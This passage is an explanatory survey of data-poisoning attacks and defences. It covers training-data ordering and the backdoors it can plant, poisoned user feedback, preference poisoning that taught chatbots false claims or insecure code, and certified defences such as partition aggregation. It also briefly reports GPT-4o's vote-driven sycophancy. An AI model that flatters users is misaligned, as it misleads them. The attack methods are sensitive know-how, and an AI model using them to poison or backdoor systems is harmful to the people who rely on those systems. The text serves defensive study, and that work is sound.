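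An attacker inside the training system can influence a model by reordering its training data, even if every example is genuine and none is missing. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), by Shumailov and colleagues, introduced attacks that change only this order. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual batch-by-batch training method.

A model with one parameter is enough to show why order matters. Suppose it estimates the share of herons in a set of 50 heron pictures and 50 crane pictures. The estimate starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each heron and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each crane. If herons and cranes alternate, the estimate stays between about 0.45 and 0.55. With the same pictures, it ends at 0.995 if all the cranes come first and at 0.005 if all the herons do.

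The same effect occurs in neural networks, usually in a weaker form. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gradients of two batches at the starting parameters. A gradient shows how the error changes as the parameters change, and training moves the parameters a small step of size *s* against it. After both batches, the parameters have moved by about −*s*(*g*₁ + *g*₂) in either order. But the algorithm computes the second gradient after it has already taken the first step, so the two orders end in slightly different places. For small steps, the difference is about

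*s*²(*H*₂*g*₁ − *H*₁*g*₂),

where *H*₁ and *H*₂ describe how each batch's gradient changes as the parameters change. A random order tends to average these differences out over many batches. An attacker can arrange the batches so that the differences add up.

To reorder the examples, the attacker has to control the data after it leaves storage and before it reaches the training algorithm. Controlling the data loader is enough, and in some systems so is controlling the random number generator that shuffles the examples. The attacker doesn't need to know the model being trained. They can observe the data during the first pass, train a substitute model on it, and rank the examples by how badly the substitute predicts them. From the second pass onwards, they deliver the data in an order based on that ranking.

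Shumailov and colleagues tested four such orders on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and AG News (news articles in four categories). One order runs from the examples with the lowest error to those with the highest, and another runs the opposite way. The other two alternate between the easier and harder halves, either starting at the extremes and working inwards or starting in the middle and working outwards. The table shows test accuracy with batches of 64 examples.

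| Order of the data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91% | 74% | 90% |
| Lowest error first | 27% | 48% | 46% |
| Highest error first | 31% | 43% | 37% |
| From the extremes inwards | 25% | 58% | 89% |
| From the middle outwards | 30% | 24% | 56% |

The damage varied widely with the order and the dataset. The order that works inwards from the extremes hardly affected the news classifier but ruined the CIFAR-10 model. With 32 examples per batch, that order and the one that starts with the lowest error both left the CIFAR-10 model with under 11% accuracy, about as good as guessing.

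In the CIFAR-100 test that worked outwards from the middle, the model got 89% of its training examples right but only 24% of the test examples, so a learner who monitored only training accuracy might think that training was going well. Nearly anyone who tested the finished model would notice a problem, though they might suspect a bug or bad settings before they suspected an attack.

Shumailov and colleagues also found that an attacker can plant a backdoor by choosing the order of the training examples, which would be much harder to notice. The attacker works out how the parameters would change if the model trained on pictures with the trigger, then finds and delivers batches of genuine pictures that would change them in nearly the same way. The model learns to react to a trigger it has never seen. The theoretical limits on removing data don't rule this out, because they don't account for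 the order of the examples.

An attacker who can run code in the data loader might have easier ways to do harm, such as altering examples in memory. But reordering has the advantage of leaving the stored files intact, so they still match their hashes and none are missing. A learner could detect the attack by recording the order in which examples arrive and comparing it with the order its random seed should have produced. This works only if the attacker controls neither the seed nor the record.

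The published results are for models that are tiny by 2026 standards, and there seems to be no published test on a large language model. The method might not transfer easily, because it uses one full pass over the data to prepare the attack, and developers often train language models on most of their text only once. An attacker would then have to study the data before training starts, as an employee with read access to the archive could, and would also need to control the loader during the run.

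## What can users and devices do to the data they send back?

Many models keep learning from data that users send back after release. An email filter learns from the messages people mark as spam or not spam, and antivirus companies learn from suspicious files that anyone can upload. App stores rank products by ratings, chatbot developers train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and manufacturers collect measurements from devices they have sold. Anyone who can open an account or buy a device can add to this data without breaking into anything.

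### Accounts and devices

Suppose the birdwatching app asks its users to name the species in each other's photographs. A malicious user can label a heron "crane" or leave it unlabelled. They can't delete anyone else's label, so they can suppress other people's data only indirectly.

Users could flood the app with false labels, but to halve the share of genuine labels, they would have to send as many false labels as there are genuine ones. False reporting can do more damage if the app removes every photograph that gets enough complaints, because an attacker can then get photographs deleted just by submitting complaints. Similarly, if the app keeps only the majority label, attackers can outvote the genuine labels and cause the app to discard them.

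In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes cases from his anti-abuse work at Google. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in two app stores. He also found people on a black-market forum discussing how to use Google's reporting systems against a competitor. Some attackers buy fake likes for an innocent person's content so that the platform will punish that person.

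Someone who controls a device has more direct power, but usually only over that device.

| Action | Ordinary account | Control of a device |
|---|---|---|
| Insert false data | Yes, in its own name | Yes, in the device's name |
| Withhold its own data | Yes | Yes, perhaps without the owner noticing |
| Suppress other people's data | Only by flooding, false reporting or outvoting | Only if their data passes through the device |

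Blocking data from a few devices can remove a rare group from the dataset. For example, if only 3 of 500 sound recorders are in salt marshes, blocking those 3 removes every salt marsh recording. An intruder who stops a computer from reporting security events hides the intrusion from the computer's defenders and from any model trained on those reports.

### An early experiment on spam filters

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for example every week, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker only sends email, which the filter correctly learns is spam.

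SpamBayes gives each word *w* a score of about

*s* / (*s* + *h*),

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose "heron" appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages, so its score is 0. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages containing "heron", the score rises to 0.66, and the filter begins to treat the word as a sign of spam.

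The attacker can do this to thousands of words at once by filling each message with a dictionary. When such messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates their share of the training text. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail together.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to hide one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use, which may keep the recipient from seeing the bid even though the attacker never touches it. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words stopped the filter from recognising 60% of the target emails as legitimate.

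One defence trained the filter with and without each new message and rejected any message that harmed the filter too much. In a small test, it caught all the dictionary messages and rejected no ordinary spam. It couldn't catch the attack aimed at a single email, because the harm appears only when that email arrives.

### A campaign against Gmail

Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to train Gmail's filter to let spam through by reporting huge amounts of it as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

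This is good evidence that attackers poison feedback in practice, and it comes from someone with inside knowledge. It doesn't show how well the attacks work, because he gives neither the share of reports the spammers controlled nor the effect on the filter. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so spammers who misled one part might still have failed.

A case from malware detection is harder to interpret. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes mutated versions of a ransomware program on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products. Some of the files couldn't run but were still classified as the same ransomware family. AVID lists this as poisoning, but the ransomware label isn't clearly wrong, because a broken copy of ransomware is still suspicious. The greater danger is that a detector trained on many such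 files learns to associate ransomware with features that the broken copies share with harmless programs.

### How many votes does it take to bury a correction?

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. An algorithm decides which notes to publish. It models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ,

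where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is the user's leniency, *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the political leanings of the user and the note. The last term is meant to stop one political side from promoting or burying a note by itself. The basic rule is to publish a note if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

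For *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 users. When about 12% of the users (about 1,290 accounts) marked down every note they thought helpful, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The users didn't need to coordinate to cause this.

The algorithm tries to remove users whose ratings often disagree with its final decisions. In the simulation, this worked when there were few bad raters, but once they made up around 12% of raters, they had shifted the decisions enough that their ratings no longer looked unusual. The threshold depends on the simulation's assumptions about how people rate, and X may have other defences against fake accounts.

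### Votes on chatbot answers

User votes can change a chatbot's behaviour even when nobody is trying to attack it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a training signal. The company thinks the votes contributed to the problem, along with other changes, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests, but the company began withdrawing it after three days.

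*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a malicious user could exploit such votes to teach a model something false. The user can't write the model's answers, but can ask it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then vote for the false one. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mix of these votes and ordinary feedback. The table shows how often the trained model picked the false answer from two options.

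| False claim | Malicious votes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 51% to 65% |
| Fake financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 34% | 81% |
| Fake financial news | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary votes | 34% | 73% |

The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes rather than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

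The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even 2,000 malicious votes out of 5,000 didn't make it repeat the false facts, and with 5,000 out of 10,000 it repeated them in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to teach. With 200 malicious votes, 60% of the model's programs for the targeted task switched off a security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behavior the model already has than to teach it new information. They also tried a training method that learns from pairs of answers instead of single votes, and the false answer appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice tests.

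Attackers who can add whole examples to a preference dataset need to add relatively few. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs of answers that favoured or criticised a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They then trained a reward model, which scores answers and guides the chatbot's later training. In one dataset, adding pairs equal to 4.6% of the original number made the reward model prefer answers that praised the subject over answers people had originally preferred 95% of the time, up from 31%. In another dataset, adding 1% raised the rate from 62% to 91%.

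That second dataset came from votes on Reddit, so ordinary accounts had some influence over it. But the attacker in the experiment also wrote the answers, which a user who only votes can't do. Training the reward model and the chatbot on different data reduced the effect.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* shows that testing each dataset separately can miss an attack. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 2% of preference pairs created a backdoor when the model trained directly on the pairs. When developers trained a separate reward model first, swapping 5% of the pairs failed on its own but worked if attackers had also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in the earlier fine-tuning stage. These attackers could edit the datasets directly, so the percentages don't show how many accounts a voter would need.

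### Why continuous retraining helps an attacker

Someone who poisons a fixed dataset usually has to finish before training starts. But if a model is retrained every week on new reports, an attacker can send poisoned reports, see how the new model behaves, and change tactics, which allows about 52 attempts a year.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, studied an extreme version, in which the attacker sees the model's parameters after every update. The attack depends on how one batch of data affects the model's error on test data. For a small training step of size β, the change in error is about

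−β(*g*ₜₑₛₜ · *g*ᵦₐₜ꜀ₕ),

where the two *g* terms are the gradients of the error on the test data and on the batch. Usually the gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the error falls. The attacker spends many updates making small changes that keep accuracy normal but turn this product strongly negative for one coming batch. When the model trains on that batch, it suddenly gets much worse.

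In one simulation, an attacker interfered with the last 2 of 42 passes over an image classifier's training data, or 4.76% of everything the model received. A final batch of entirely genuine data then reduced the classifier's accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Without the earlier interference, a single poisoned batch reduced accuracy only to 72.07%. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) notes that spreading the effect over many updates avoids conspicuous changes to the data.

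An ordinary user couldn't cause this collapse. It occurred in a simulation where participants send model updates, as in federated learning, and the attacker alters them directly. When the attacker could alter only images, the largest drops were about 12 percentage points. When the attacker controlled only 10% of each batch, the largest drop was about 6 points. The attacker also had to know which batch was coming.

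### Limits, reputation and delay

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. For example, if a user's *k*th report has a weight of 1/*k*, 100 reports from one account have a total weight of about five.

Limits make attacks more expensive, but don't rule them out. If 100 malicious votes are enough and each account can cast five, the attacker needs 20 accounts. A service's size doesn't protect it if the number of votes needed stays constant, though Hillel and colleagues tested this only up to 10,000 ordinary votes. Bursztein adds that widespread use of such limits has helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses.

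Account reputation systems give new accounts little weight until they have a record of reliable contributions. An attacker then has to spend time building up each account or steal old ones. An attacker can still behave well for months before sending false reports.

Delaying the use of new data gives the learner time to find fake accounts and discard their contributions before training. It also prevents an attacker from tailoring each contribution to the current model, because the model will have changed by the time it trains on that data. Delay would presumably weaken the accumulative attack most, especially if the learner also shuffled the delayed data. But a spam filter with a week's delay takes at least a week to learn about a new kind of spam.

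### Honest users who disagree

A filter that keeps data only from users who usually agree with the majority can also exclude honest people with unusual knowledge or tastes. Suppose a rare crane has spread to one region, where 4% of the app's users live, and they label it correctly while everyone else thinks it is a heron. Another 2% of users are vandals who label herons as cranes. If the app ignores everyone who often disagrees with the majority about herons, two-thirds of the people it excludes are honest, and it loses the labels it most needs, just as it would in an omission attack.

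Chatbot feedback has the same problem because, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes, honest annotators differ systematically. In the Community Notes simulations, differences in strictness among honest users could keep more than 80% of helpful notes unpublished, even without attackers.

Limits on each internet address can also be unfair to people who share one, such as students at the same school. New users have no reputation yet, even if they know more about cranes than anyone else on the app. A learner can reduce these harms by comparing users with others in the same region and having an expert check some of the rejected labels. But an attacker who knows this can pretend to be from the region with the cranes.

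## How can a learner detect missing or altered data?

An integrity check can show that a file arrived unchanged, but not that every file arrived. If a learner has hashes for 1,000 heron pictures but receives only 900 of the pictures, it can confirm that those 900 are the originals, but it can't tell whether an attacker blocked the other 100.

### How discarding altered files can help an attacker

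Suppose a client downloads the images on a list and discards every image whose hash doesn't match the listed one. The table shows what could happen to one picture of a flying heron.

| What happened to the picture | What the client finds | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Matching hash | The original |
| The website shrank it to load faster | Wrong hash | Nothing |
| An attacker replaced it with a crane | Wrong hash | Nothing |
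| An attacker changed one pixel | Wrong hash | Nothing |
| The website closed | No file | Nothing |
| An attacker blocked the download | No file | Nothing |

The check stops an attacker who wants the model to learn from the crane. But an attacker who only wants to keep the heron out of the dataset still succeeds, because the client deletes the altered sample.

Harmless changes to images are common enough to hide malicious ones. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that only a third of the images in CC-3M still matched their original hashes, and that another 1.8 million were online but had changed. Suppose 33 of the listed images show flying herons and 11 of those still match their hashes. An attacker who controls the websites that host those 11 can change one byte in each so that they fail the hash check. If the learner discards images that fail, the dataset is left with no flying herons.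 The number of failed checks, already about 1.8 million, rises by only 11. The attacker can work out which 11 to alter because the hashes are public.

The client could use a looser check, such as a perceptual hash, which changes little or not at all when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The website's smaller copy would then pass. Carlini and colleagues point out, though, that an attacker can design a poisoned image to fool a perceptual hash, so the looser check loses less data but lets through some tampered images.

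A better response to a failed check is to look for the original elsewhere. A matching hash proves that a file is the right one wherever it comes from, so the client can accept a copy from a web archive or a backup. This works only if another copy exists, and the maintainers of many web datasets keep none. The client can also set the changed images aside and have someone look at those from rare groups.

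### Completeness checks

A completeness check is only useful if the attacker can't alter the record of what should have arrived. The sender can, for example, sign a manifest that lists every file with its hash and gives the total number of files. A learner that receives 9,940 of 10,000 listed files then knows which 60 are missing. An attacker might also block the manifest or substitute an older one that lists fewer files, so the learner should refuse data that comes without a manifest and check the manifest's date.

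Sequence numbers work better for data that arrives continuously. A sensor can number its records and sign each number together with the reading. If records 4 and 6 arrive without record 5, the learner knows it is missing. But if the attacker blocks everything after record 900, no later number arrives to reveal the gap. The sensor can reduce this risk by sending a signed message with its latest record number at the same time every day, so the learner can also treat a missing message as a warning.

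The learner can acknowledge each record it receives, and the sender can resend any record that isn't acknowledged. If resending doesn't help, the sender can send a warning over another network. An attacker can block the acknowledgements instead of the data, so a missing acknowledgement doesn't tell the sender whether the record arrived. An acknowledgement also shows only that the record reached the learner's computer, where an insider may later delete it.

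An append-only log can reveal such deletions. Each new entry includes a hash of the log so far, so changing or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. Anyone who kept one of those later hashes can detect the change. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log for web datasets, modelled on certificate transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Clients could then check that they all had the same addresses, captions and hashes. This would reveal if a maintainer, or someone who had broken into the maintainer's account, gave one client a shorter or false list.

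A client can also try to download the data from more than one network. If a picture loads from a data centre in another country but not from the client's office, something near the office may be blocking it. To avoid downloading everything twice, the client can retry only the failures from a second network. This method can't detect blocking by a website owner who refuses everyone, or by an attacker close to the website's server. Some sites also turn away visitors from certain countries for their own reasons, so a difference between locations doesn't prove an attack.

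None of these checks can reveal data that someone suppressed before it was recorded. If an intruder stops a device from recording salt marshes, the device's sequence numbers will still have no gap. The article that Baidu Baike wouldn't let Yang and Roberts create would be missing from any manifest of that site, even one with a valid signature.

A dishonest data provider can also write the manifest after deciding what to withhold. The learner can prevent this by getting the manifest from closer to the source. In the earlier example of a polluter who withholds 400 of 1,000 wetland records, if each sensor sent its own signed count directly to the learner, the learner would notice that records were missing.

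A learner that can see gaps in its data might still not know whether an attack caused them. In the attacks that Koyuncu and colleagues describe, the learner can see every gap, but the attacker keeps the gaps few enough to pass for ordinary missing data.

### Comparing the data with what the learner expects

A learner that can't tell why data is missing can still check whether some groups have lost more than others. Suppose a list contains 300 pictures of flying herons, and a third of all the listed images still match their hashes. The learner expects about 100 flying herons. If each picture survives or disappears independently, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

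√(300 × ⅓ × ⅔) ≈ 8.

A count of 60 would be almost five standard deviations too low. That would hardly ever happen by chance, so the learner should investigate.

Real losses aren't independent, because when a website closes, all its pictures disappear. If the 300 pictures are on 30 websites with ten pictures each, and each website's pictures survive or disappear together, the standard deviation of the number received is about 26. A count of 60 or lower then happens by chance about 8% of the time. An attacker could remove 40 of the 100 pictures the learner would otherwise have received, and the loss would look much like ordinary website closures.

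Rare groups are even harder to check. If the list has only nine pictures of a rare heron, all nine disappear by chance 2.6% of the time, even if the losses are independent. A learner that checks 1,000 equally rare species should expect to lose about 26 of them completely without any attack. Rare groups are also the easiest for an attacker to erase. The learner also has to choose the right groups, because the number of herons may look normal even when every picture of a flying heron is missing.

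A learner can also compare the data with an independent sample, as the auditor may do in Koyuncu and colleagues' threat model. The sample size needed depends on how much the attacker has distorted the data.

In the wetlands example, clean water and herons agree (both present or both absent) in 70% of the true records but in 50% of the records the polluter passes on. An auditor who visits 100 wetlands at random should find agreement in about 70 of them. That is four standard deviations above the 50 expected from the polluter's data, so a small survey would probably expose the attack. If the true figure were only 52%, the auditor would have to visit about 10,000 wetlands for an equally clear result.

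A learner can detect large distortions with a few independent samples, but needs many more to detect small ones. The samples also have to reach the learner by a route that the attacker doesn't control.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

A learner can also limit the harm from missing or altered data without detecting it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method with a mathematical guarantee that covers both. It works as follows:

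1. A function assigns each training example to one of *k* groups, called partitions, based only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder.
2. The learner trains a separate model on each partition.
3. Each model votes on the class of a new input, and the class with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

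Inserting or deleting an example changes only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. The other examples stay in their partitions because their assignment doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset.

In the worst case, each change turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the prediction is safe against any combination of insertions and deletions up to

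(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2,

rounded down. Here *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't.

Suppose 170 models label a photograph "heron" and 60 label it "crane". After 55 changes, the votes could at worst be tied at 115 each, and a tie goes to the class with the lower number. If that class is "heron", up to 55 changes can't alter the prediction. If it is "crane", the guarantee covers only 54 changes.

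A replacement counts as two changes because it deletes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different partition. The guarantee therefore covers 55 deletions but only 27 replacements. This makes a strict hash check more useful, because if the client discards every swapped picture, each counts as one deletion and the guarantee covers 55 of them.

The learner can calculate the guarantee from the data it received, even if an attacker has already interfered with it. If the vote is now 170 to 60 for "heron", restoring any 55 missing examples would not change the prediction. Examples that would have been missing without the attack don't count towards this limit if the only question is whether the attack changed the prediction.

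Levine and Feizi also sort the examples in each partition and fix the random choices made in training, so the order in which data arrives doesn't affect the trained model. This wouldn't stop an attacker inside the training system from reordering the examples after they are sorted.

The guarantee is that the prediction would be the same, but that prediction can still be wrong. This matters most for rare groups. If only 11 of the training pictures show flying herons and the learner divides the data into 50 partitions, at least 39 of the models are trained without any of those pictures. The majority may then misclassify flying herons even without an attack.

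### The cost in accuracy and scale

The table shows results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images still have a correct and guaranteed prediction.

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
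| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

The guarantee can never exceed *k*/2 changes, so protection against large attacks requires many partitions, which leaves fewer examples for each model. Models can learn to recognize digits from 20 or 50 examples, but they need more for photographs. With 50 partitions, the CIFAR-10 models have about 1,000 images each, and their vote is 70% accurate, compared with 91% for the normally trained model in the data-ordering experiments. The guarantee of nine changes is also far below the 223 deletions that Barash and colleagues allowed in their omission attacks on the same dataset.

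Levine and Feizi also designed a version that defends against attackers who can only change labels. Each model learns from all the images but uses only the labels from its own partition. With 1,000 partitions, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and was 89% accurate. But it assumes that the images are complete and genuine, so it offers no guarantee against omission.

The loss of accuracy is much greater on a larger dataset. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% for a single model to 35.9% with three partitions and 18.3% with 16. Even 16 partitions can guarantee protection against at most eight changes.

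Computing time was less of a problem. With 16 partitions, Wang and Feizi reduced total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9 hours by using narrower networks for the smaller partitions, although making predictions took six to eight times as long. They suggest estimating how many partitions a learner can use by dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples one model needs for acceptable accuracy.

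The method can also help against attacks larger than the guarantee covers. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by adding a large black square to 64 training images and changing their labels. The backdoor worked 85% of the time on a single model and 57% of the time with 16 partitions. With 1,281 altered images, it worked 99% of the time on both. Partitioning helps against the smaller attack because each model may see too few altered images to learn the trigger. It wouldn't protect against omission, since each model also sees fewer of the genuine examples that remain.

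### Later versions

Researchers have since found ways to get larger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) overlaps the models' training sets in a structured way. Another method, Run-Off Election, adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. Temporal Aggregation, which Wang and Feizi also describe, trains the models on data from different periods. It gives a guarantee against attacks that start late or don't last long, which could suit a model that learns from new data every week.

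The voting may be hard to improve much. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and its models learn from as few examples as possible. Larger gains would then have to come from models that need less data.

Partitioning the data is promising for fine-tuning language models, because each copy of the model has already learned a great deal before it is trained on its small share. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to change which tool is called.

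The combined model picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Measuring how much accuracy was lost by dividing the data would require a comparison with a model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, though running the copies in parallel would reduce this. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not data that was missing or poisoned when the original model was trained.

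In a second test, Ghitu and Wicker divided people's preferences between chatbot answers into 20 partitions. With ordinary voting, nine changes provably couldn't alter the answer's first word or word fragment on 46% of prompts for one model and 10% for another. Run-Off Election raised these figures to 62% and 42%.

Other recent work either covers only altered data or is still limited by the shortage of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the models' inner workings to calculate how well a vote resists changed labels, but doesn't cover missing examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that learn from networks of linked items. On smaller datasets, if an attacker can change both labels and links, the learner can use only about ten partitions, which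 gives hardly any guarantee against even one change.

### What official guidance recommends

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The guidance is much more useful against altered data than against missing data.

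The agencies recommend protecting data against alteration with hashes, signatures on the original data and on every revision, and a signed, append-only record of changes. They also tell dataset curators to download the listed files again periodically and check them for changes. A learner that followed this advice would catch most tampering that occurs after the data is first hashed or signed.

The agencies define data security to include protection against unauthorised destruction, and their append-only record could reveal that someone had deleted stored data. They also recommend regular audits and representative training data, which might help a learner notice a missing group. They recommend checking that metadata, the information describing a dataset, is complete, but records can still be missing from the dataset when it is. They don't recommend checking that every expected record arrived,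 for example with counts or sequence numbers.

Some of the agencies' advice could make omission worse. They tell downloaders to "discard any data that does not pass the hash check", so altered files end up missing from the dataset. They don't warn that the discarded files may include many genuine pictures, or that an attacker may want the client to discard them. Their advice for a learner's own database is safer. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they tell the learner to abort the run and audit the data. An attacker could use this to delay training, but the learner would know that something is wrong.

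For web crawls, which have no original hashes, the agencies suggest trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. This makes a false caption harder to insert, but it also excludes all the correctly labelled photographs of a rare heron if they appear only on one birdwatcher's site. An attacker could also cause other pictures to be excluded by taking down enough copies of them. Anomaly detection, which the agencies also recommend, can remove genuine examples because they are unusual.

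Two of the agencies' other recommendations look weak in light of the research. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents even as the clean data grows. The agencies also suggest using several models together, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. Deep Partition Aggregation is based on this idea, but the approach works reliably only if the models train on separate data. If they share a dataset, one poisoned example can affect every model, and an example missing from the dataset is missing for all of them.

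The agencies also say that sudden, dramatic changes are more likely to be an attack, while slow ones are more likely to be data drift, the gradual change in real-world data that makes models less accurate over time. If an attacker removed a few heron pictures a month while ordinary websites were closing, the losses would look like drift by this rule. A learner could improve its chances of noticing such an attack by recording the source, subject and cause of each failed download, then checking whether heron pictures fail to download more often than pictures of other birds from the same websites.
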